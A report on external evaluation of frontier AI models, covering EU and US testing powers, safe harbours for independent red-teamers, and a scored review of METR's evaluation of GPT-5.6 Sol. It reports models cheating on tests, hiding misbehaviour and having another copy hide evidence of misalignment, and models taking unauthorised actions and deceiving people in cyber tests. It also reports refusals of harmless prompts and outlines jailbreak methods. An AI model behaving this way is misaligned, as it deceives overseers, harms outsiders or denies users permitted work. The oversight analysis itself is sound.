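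Evaluators get better terms for testing a model after its release than before it, which is odd because earlier findings could still change the release decision. After release, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, the developer has to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable public version, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' chains of thought where available. It also has to publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. If they follow its disclosure procedure, it can't normally delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days.

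### The Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission can also test a model itself, through the AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the company obeys the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. A company that refuses access can face a fine.

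The Act mentions access through APIs and source code but doesn't define the extent of that access. According to the law firm CMS, a draft regulation would have let the Commission demand access to a model's API, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

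The European Commission's adopted text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), keeps all four kinds of access. It also lets the Commission ask to inspect and change a system's state while using it, and to have every level of access the company gives its employees. The Commission can order employee-level access whenever an evaluation requires it, whereas METR has to negotiate for it.

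The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum speeds as well as a deadline, because an evaluator who needs 5,000 runs can't finish in time if the company's server allows only ten an hour. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. This protects the tests from leaking and makes it harder for the company to prepare a defence before the evaluation ends.

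The Commission can appoint outside experts to make up for its shortage of staff. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from its scientific panel, or through ordinary public procurement. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must also declare their interests.

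This is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist question that covers only current employment. However, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio know the most about testing frontier models partly because they have worked with the developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, and the Commission would be unwise to exclude them, but a company under investigation could cite their contracts with developers as grounds for an objection. The Commission can dismiss an expert over an objection only if the company clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal requirements.

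In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the company broke the Act and there is a risk of serious harm. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

These are the strongest access rights that any outside evaluator of frontier models has, but they don't replace routine testing. The Commission can begin an evaluation only on one of the two grounds in Article 92, and the Act doesn't oblige it to test every new model. The appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the articles on their appointment give them no right to publish, whereas METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic.

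### Government testing by agreement

The United States relies mainly on voluntary testing. CAISI, the federal testing centre, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies can join the tests, including in classified settings.

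Classified testing is valuable, but the public learns little from it. NIST says the purpose is to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed, and its announcement doesn't mention publishing results.

CAISI is also exposed to politics. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days, and White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. The article adds that the centre has no permanent basis in law. A future administration could therefore close it or change its work without asking Congress.

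In June 2026, President Trump added a separate review of models' hacking abilities by executive order. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs secret benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then give the government access before release. The law firm Alston & Bird says in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that the order expressly states it creates no power to license models or require approval.

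Officials agreed the details with leading companies in August but did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported the main points from people familiar with the talks. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and their own staff may have only limited access to it during that time. The framework appears to exclude models that anyone can download. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not released the framework as of 10 September.

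It is easy to justify keeping test questions secret, but much harder to justify hiding from the public which models the framework covers or who reviews them. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Nolan's readers that the rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what it contains.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would add time and expense, but it would give the government a second opinion without revealing the tests.

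Britain's institute also works by agreement. It has no regulation to enforce, so a company can refuse to work with it without penalty. Microsoft announced an agreement with it in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

UK AISI's record also shows why a developer may want safety conditions of its own. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests in July 2026. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive software maintainers there. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. It is now building network controls and live monitoring. A private evaluator, the security firm Irregular, made a similar mistake when a faulty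 test setup let a Meta model break into another company's systems. Evaluators who receive a model without safeguards should have to show that they can contain it.

### The White House accord

The pledge that six companies made at the White House on 29 September 2026 asks for more than a test of each model. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

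- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The board committee is a useful addition because directors can demand changes. If an auditor reports only to the team that hired it, its criticism may not reach anyone else. But none of the four promises includes publishing the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and no testing method. Nor does the accord define "independent".

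Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

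The auditors may start a month before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Auditors who start early could use the time to criticise the drafts.

### State laws

No American state yet requires frontier developers to undergo outside review. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual outside audits, but they won't begin until 2028 at the earliest.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure instead. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. It must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved when it releases a new frontier model.

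A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. But the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework. If a developer's framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for bioweapons risks, and the developer skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The fine is small for companies of this size, so embarrassment may deter them more.

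New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Both states' rules could be short-lived, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

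## Testing without the developer's invitation

Almost every evaluation described so far depends on an invitation from a developer or the authority of a government. Some researchers think evaluators are independent only if they need no permission. They test models after release, usually through accounts that anyone can open, and publish what they find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues for protecting this work. Many of its 23 authors had tested commercial models themselves, so they were also seeking protection for their own research.

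### Why invitations are not enough

Teams invited by the developer mostly look for a few severe dangers. Ordinary users also encounter biased answers, leaks of private data, fake sexual images and instructions for self-harm. A company is unlikely to invite an artist to test whether its image generator copies other people's work, but one artist tested Midjourney anyway and found what Longpre and colleagues call a "visual plagiarism problem".

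Outsiders have also found weaknesses in developers' safeguards. They got past GPT-4's refusals by writing prompts in languages with little training data, and removed models' safety training through the companies' own fine-tuning services.

An invitation can depend on knowing the right people. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI help researchers get into its access programmes, while other applicants may never hear back. This evidence comes from informal conversations, so it doesn't prove favouritism. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) adds that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. Invited evaluators can't test everything, and companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide what goes untested. None of this evidence shows that invited evaluators' findings are wrong.

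### How companies deter uninvited tests

A graduate student who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to stalk someone has to ask it, and the terms of service probably forbid the question. The company can then close her account, which she may need for the rest of her research. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist without warning or explanation. Lost fees can quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

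A more recent case shows how hard it can be to learn why an account was banned. In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". Log4j had recently posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity led to the ban.

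Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is debatable whether tricking a chatbot falls under either law, but researchers still have reason to worry. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT was hacking.

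Other obstacles affect the quality of the results. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, point to rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period and can make large tests impractical. Companies can also change a product without telling anyone. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relays users' complaints that an update in late August made Google's Gemini app refuse harmless creative writing and even a question about formatting a document. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The complaints are weak evidence about what Google changed, but a researcher who measured refusals on 20 August and again on 1 September might have tested two different products without knowing it.

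Some researchers respond by choosing milder topics, for example testing text when images would reveal more. Others share their findings only with close contacts, so the public and other researchers learn about flaws late or not at all.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first, a **legal safe harbour**, commits the company not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. The company treats the research as authorised under the hacking law, makes no copyright claim against researchers who bypass its safeguards, and waives any terms of service that forbid the test. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

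A company's promise can't protect testers from criminal prosecution, and some images are illegal to generate even as a test. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has pushed the department to explain how this policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop.

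Under a **technical safe harbour**, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts. It can't restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests. It must also offer an appeal and restore accounts it suspended wrongly.

To qualify for either protection, researchers have to follow the company's disclosure policy. Their duties typically include:

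- testing only the systems that the policy covers
- reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoiding harm to users, disruption of the service and destruction of data
- leaving other people's data alone and, if a flaw exposes some, stopping the test, reporting the flaw and deleting all copies

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had met these conditions. This weakened their promises when researchers most needed them, because a company embarrassed by a finding could declare that the research had been in bad faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company doesn't have sole discretion over this decision.

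They also sketch a way to protect accounts. The student testing for stalking advice would register beforehand, giving her name, university, API key, topic and timetable. If her prompts set off an alarm, the company would look up her registration and check that she belongs to a recognised institution, that her prompts fit her plan, and that she has followed the disclosure rules. If it still suspended her, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who must answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

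Alternatively, companies could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

### Reporting flaws

The 90-day period comes from software security, where researchers and companies have long practised coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The maker can protect its users first, but the deadline prevents it from burying the report. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can help. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes VINCE, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University that receives outsiders' reports and coordinates the response.

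AI researchers had no standard routine for reporting flaws at the time of the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he did little more than write a paper and post it online. He pointed out that a flaw in a model can affect every business that builds on it, and that it isn't clear whom a researcher should tell.

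Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure as a possible solution. It extends software vulnerability disclosure to ethical and safety problems, and includes automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. AI needs a dispute process more than ordinary software does because a leaked password is clearly a security failure, while people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on immigration is biased.

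Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than those in ordinary software. Programmers can often correct a faulty line of code, but a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and training it to resist one jailbreak may not stop a similar one. If there is still no fix after 90 days, publishing the exact prompts would help attackers, but staying silent would leave users unaware of the risk. The best compromise is usually to describe the weakness publicly and withhold the working prompts. Some flaws are easier to address, though. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon, said at the workshop that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

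### Company policies in 2024

Longpre and colleagues examined the public policies of seven companies, looking at researcher access, legal protection and the enforcement of usage rules. They found large differences:

| Company | Protection for uninvited researchers | Gives reasons for blocking a request | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
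| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No |
| Google | No safe harbour found | To some extent | No |
| Inflection | No safe harbour found | To some extent | Yes |
| Midjourney | No safe harbour found | No | Yes |

Klyman and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, concluded that no company offered comprehensive protection, though they credit Google with some legal protection for security research. But written policies don't show how often companies enforce them, and Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their account of researchers' experiences came mainly from people who had gone ahead with their tests, so it can't show how many others gave up.

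### What has changed since

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for safe harbours. OpenAI had already added academic safety research to its policy after reading a draft of the survey. Anthropic later began paying for new universal jailbreaks.

By 2025, safe harbour promises were fairly common among companies whose disclosure policies addressed AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

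These policies often exclude the flaws that safety researchers study. Jailbreaks came up 11 times in the policies, but only three companies accepted reports of them. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is weak when the user is dangerous, since someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may poison somebody else.

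In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt, as reported in Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). It covers unintended outcomes as well as security vulnerabilities. In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the adopting company promises to exempt researchers from restrictive terms of service and not to sue them. But the statement contains no explicit promise about suspended accounts and doesn't specify who decides what counts as good faith. It also can't authorise tests on anyone else's systems, so a researcher who tests an AI agent on a real shopping site may need the shop's permission as well as the developer's.

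OpenAI (2026) announced a public programme in March that rewards people for reporting safety flaws. It pays, for example, for reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope and go to private programmes. One of these now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biology safeguards, double the earlier reward, according to OpenAI. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that researchers had to apply for the earlier version of this private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic had similar terms. Researchers who accept such terms are again testing at the developer's invitation. The post also reports that OpenAI's public programme had rewarded only six findings. That could mean there were few flaws to find, that few people looked, or that the rules were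 too narrow.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) now scores 13 companies on whether they disclose their policy on suing good-faith evaluators. This puts some pressure on companies, but because the question is about disclosure, a company could in principle score well by publishing a hostile policy.

American law has changed less. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour for research on generative AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes some progress on copyright but says that good-faith AI research still has no clear legal safe harbour. Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security, so someone who tests a model for racial bias may have less protection than someone who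 tests it for security flaws.

In Europe, the Code of Practice's terms for testing after release cover only evaluators the developer selects. Klyman and colleagues want legislators to require safe harbours if companies won't adopt them, and they note that the EU already protects independent research on social media.

### Misuse disguised as research

The main objection to safe harbours is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Somebody who wants a recipe for nerve gas could call the request a safety test and demand that the company leave the account open. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, so a person who uses the recipe to hurt people loses that protection. Brundage and colleagues also reject blanket immunity and think developers can offer conditional protection by contract before any law requires it.

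This is a good answer to the concern about lawsuits. A poisoner is unlikely to worry about being sued for breaching the terms of service, so a company gives up little by promising not to sue researchers. The answer is less convincing for account suspensions, because a review comes too late if the person already has the recipe for a poison. Registering and vetting researchers helps, and a company can protect a researcher's account from suspension without switching off the model's refusals. Still, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of misuse needs more empirical study.

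Vetting also brings back the need for permission. An artist with no university affiliation might fail the first check in the registration scheme, and a company that lets universities do the vetting could leave out universities that criticise it. It would be reasonable to require vetting for tests involving weapons and hacking, where one success could be disastrous, and to let anyone who follows the conduct rules test for bias, privacy leaks or bad advice.

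Even with a safe harbour, outside researchers can't see what the public product hides. For example, they usually can't tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. They can test a model only after its release, when people are already using it, and can't test models that a company uses only internally. Models with downloadable weights avoid some of these problems, because researchers can run them on their own computers, where no company can suspend an account or quietly change the model. However, the best downloadable models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so researchers who choose them to avoid reprisals may miss the newest dangers.

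## The standards compared on one real evaluation

Researchers who test without an invitation have to wait until a model is public. Six documents set out terms an evaluator might work under for tests before release. In the table, "silent" means a document has no rule on a subject. The Frontier Model Forum's report only describes what companies do, so it requires nothing, even on subjects it discusses.

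| Standard | What is examined | Access | Time | Funding | Choice of method | Publication and redaction | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | A single evaluation | Open-ended queries; internals recommended | "Sufficient", with no figure | No financial control by the developer; no pay tied to results | Evaluator decides | Evaluator controls the presentation; secrets and hazards can be withheld | Voluntary |
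| Frontier Model Forum report | The developer's tests, or a model's abilities and safeguards | Minimum necessary for the purpose | Fitted to the case | No requirement | Depends on the purpose | No requirement | None |
| OpenAI's playbook | A test result and its validity | Setup advice; reasoning where needed | Silent | Silent | Harness must fit the claim; baseline in Codex | Lists what to disclose; silent on who approves the text | None |
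| AAL-1 | One system | Several versions, reasoning, a few documents, interviews | Weeks to a few months | Should make auditors less dependent on clients | Auditor decides | Auditor confirms that the public version is fair | None |
| AAL-2 | Systems and the company's wider practices | Grey-box, sample records, full safety case | Months at least | As AAL-1 | As AAL-1 | As AAL-1 | None |
| Anthropic's tiers | From a narrow question to the company's risks and practices | From what Anthropic chooses to employee-like | Not part of the tiers | Financial independence, though Anthropic pays one firm | METR designs its own tests | First tier needs approval; in the others Anthropic can only redact | Contract |
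| EU Code | One model, risk by risk | "Adequate" | 20 business days as an example | No financial dependence | Conclusions free from the developer's control | Evaluator controls publication, within confidentiality agreements | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act carries fines |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good case to try these standards on, because METR published most of its terms.

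### What METR received

METR had API access to the final and "railfree" models and to the raw chain of thought. It also had a Codex setup guide and OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire from METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

Under the non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, and OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR could publish anything that relied only on information that is now public.

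METR published its post on 26 June, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). At the American government's request, OpenAI was first releasing the model to a small group of trusted partners, and it planned a general release in the following weeks. Most users could therefore read METR's findings before they could use the model.

### How the evaluation scores

| Standard | Met | Not met | Unclear from the public record |
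|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Open-ended queries, METR's own methods, no payment | Control of the text, if an unused veto counts | Time, computing power, staff conflicts |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Representative model, relevant documents | Nothing | How OpenAI decided what was necessary |
| OpenAI's playbook | Check for cheating | Codex baseline and budget, both missing from the post | Checks for contamination and broken tasks |
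| AAL-1 | Two versions, reasoning, some internal evidence | Staff interviews, since METR lists none | Time |
| AAL-2 | Little beyond AAL-1 | Training and computing records, full safety case | Time |
| Anthropic's tiers | First tier | Freedom from approval, employee-like access | Nothing |
| EU Code | Access to the model, financial independence | Nothing visible | Time, OpenAI's report to the AI Office |

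The June post has no AEF-1 checklist, although METR helped write the standard and had included the checklist in the *Frontier Risk Report* a month earlier. A completed checklist would have shown whether METR thought it had enough time and computing power, and should also have disclosed any conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work.

METR's finances are easier to judge. METR takes no payment for evaluations but uses free access from the companies. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the company can take them back. By that measure, METR is financially independent of OpenAI but still needs OpenAI's help to run its tests.

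The evaluation easily fits the Frontier Model Forum's report, which demands little. According to the Forum, developers usually assess risk in two stages, first a model's dangerous abilities and then the measures that limit them. METR mainly contributed to the first stage. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's post neither contradicts nor confirms this, but a reader who saw only that METR had tested the model for self-improvement could easily assume that METR had confirmed it.

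OpenAI published its playbook four weeks before METR's post, and the evaluation described in the post does not clearly meet the playbook's standard. METR's time horizons suit comparisons between models, but METR also used its evidence to judge whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. For that kind of claim, OpenAI wants the strongest realistic setup and at least a Codex baseline. METR had the Codex guide, but the only harness its post names is its own, ReAct. METR may also have run the model in Codex and left out the result.

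METR handled cheating as the playbook recommends, though. It published three estimates, one counting cheating attempts as failures, one counting them as successes, and one excluding them, so readers could see how much the result depended on that choice.

The evaluation came close to AAL-1. METR could compare two versions of the model, read its reasoning and use some internal evidence. The main gap was the lack of interviews. Written answers to a questionnaire are a poor substitute because the company has time to choose its words, and the evaluator can't immediately ask about what an answer left out. The evaluation was far from AAL-2 because METR had no records of training or computing use.

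Under the EU Code, METR's work would count towards only one of the four risks that the Code always includes, loss of human control. OpenAI would need other evaluators for the other three. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which could cover the biological part of one of them. The Code also produces evidence that the public doesn't see. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer's report to the AI Office should document external evaluations in detail, and the developer has to keep detailed records of its safety work for at least ten years. An official might therefore be able to find out how long METR had the model, which readers can't learn from METR's post.

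### Differences that are only wording

Some of the disagreement between these documents is only about terms. AEF-1 concerns "evaluations", the Frontier Model Forum prefers "assessments", and Brundage and colleagues write about "audits". In the playbook's glossary, OpenAI defines an evaluation as a particular test and an assessment as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. By these definitions, METR's software tasks were an evaluation, and its conclusion about self-improvement was an assessment. METR calls the whole thing an evaluation, but this difference in wording is unimportant.

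"Time" is more confusing because it refers to two different things. The playbook calls for evaluators to report "wall-clock time" as part of a test's budget, meaning how long the model could work on the tasks. AEF-1 and the EU Code cover how long the evaluators have to do their work. A model might get eight hours for each task in an evaluation that lasts three days or three months.

The different terms for an unrestricted model may not mean the same thing. The EU Code's version with the fewest safeguards could be the ordinary model with its external filters switched off, which would still refuse some requests, unlike a helpful-only model. METR doesn't explain in its post exactly what OpenAI removed to make the "railfree" version, so readers can't be sure which it resembles.

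"Adequate" access in the Code and "sufficient" access in AEF-1 mean much the same. The Frontier Model Forum's "minimum necessary" differs because it would favour withholding training records from METR if nobody could predict whether they would matter.

### Whether approval is compatible with independence

The sharpest disagreement is about OpenAI's right to approve the post. One could argue that the unused veto did no harm and the evaluation passes, because the review did not change METR's conclusions and AEF-1 describes completed evaluations.

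METR defends the arrangement. It considers developers' checks of a report for secrets very reasonable, and thinks evaluators learn more when companies can share technical details without those details spreading further. It also likes being able to try new kinds of evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. OpenAI's conduct gives this defence some support, because the company approved a post reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

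Still, METR's overall conclusion was convenient for OpenAI. METR did not think the model was significantly beyond the state of the art, and it found the company's ability to catch serious misalignment reassuring. The veto would matter most if METR had concluded from confidential data that OpenAI should delay the launch. OpenAI might not then have kept to the informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material.

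The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter would rule out such a veto for embedded evaluators. It allows only time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. Charles Foster, a member of METR's policy staff, signed the letter in a personal capacity. METR's June evaluation was not embedded, but it is hard to see why a company should have more control over a report just because the evaluators worked from their own office.

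Replacing approval with redaction can still leave an evaluation hard to check. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

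The June post gave several numerical estimates with their margins of error, but OpenAI had a veto. Anthropic did not control the conclusions of the November report, though much of the evidence was missing from it. The November terms are better for independence because METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion and readers would know that something was missing. But readers still have to trust METR more than they would if they could check the evidence.

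An evaluation that needs the developer's approval can be honest and useful, as METR's probably was. But it shouldn't be called independent without a warning, because independence has to hold even when the developer dislikes the result. METR gave that warning at the top of its post.

### Whether time has a fixed minimum

None of the six documents sets a minimum that applies to every evaluation. The EU Code comes closest with 20 business days, but it gives that figure only as an example.

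METR's post doesn't state how long the testing lasted, which makes its main result harder to interpret. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. With more time, it could have reworded the instructions and rerun the tasks, or built new tasks that were harder to cheat on. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks. The post doesn't state whether METR tried to fill this gap and failed, or had to stop because the launch was close. Only the second would be a reason to criticise OpenAI's terms.

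Evaluators can disagree about a fixed minimum time and still publish how long they had, as SecureBio promises to do. NDTV reports that Anthropic supplied internal data for METR's November assessment over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR was studying a company's research, so 11 weeks isn't a fair standard for testing one model, but readers can at least consider whether it was long enough.

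### Whether to examine the model or the company

AEF-1, the playbook and the EU Code's rules on outside testing mostly concern evaluations of a model or system. The Frontier Model Forum's report excludes broader company audits. AAL-2 and Anthropic's third tier also cover the company's practices.

METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it is to evaluate a model separately from its developer. METR mostly measured what the model could do, but some of its reassurance came from how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its chain of thought. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had also monitored the model's use inside the company and shared the incidents it found. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking.

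This argument is sensible, but it depends on the quality of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR could not test through an API. METR later tested the monitoring from inside the company and found weaknesses. METR therefore had good reason to want a closer look, though the weaknesses don't prove that the June conclusion was wrong, since the monitoring had caught real incidents.

The argument also gets weaker as models improve. METR warned that it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether it behaves well or hides its misbehaviour well. METR concluded that evaluators can't check this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly argued, in discussing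 the European Commission's powers, that evaluators need access to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on to detect some systemic risks that API tests miss.

Some evaluations don't need to examine the company. For example, a biosecurity group can test whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice without reading the developer's incident reports. But any conclusion that relies on the developer to notice problems is partly about the company, and METR had to base that part of its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol largely on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

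## How much access, information and time is enough

AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" access and the EU Code for "adequate" access, so a developer and an evaluator can cite the same clause and still disagree about whether the evaluator should see the training records. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make such arguments more precise by sorting what a developer could provide for a test of dangerous abilities into three Access Levels.

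### The three Access Levels

The scheme treats model access, information and time separately, because a developer can give a lot of one and little of another. It divides information into four kinds: training data, deployment plans, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. For test results, disclosure can range from a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, to the full reports and transcripts.

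| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | All internal activity, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer chose them |
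| Deployment | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Tool configurations and settings in use | Design of the harness |
| Developer's tests | Assurances about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 | More than 20 business days |
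| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Unlike an AI Assurance Level, an Access Level describes only what the evaluator receives, so a careless evaluator with AL3 access could still produce a worthless report.

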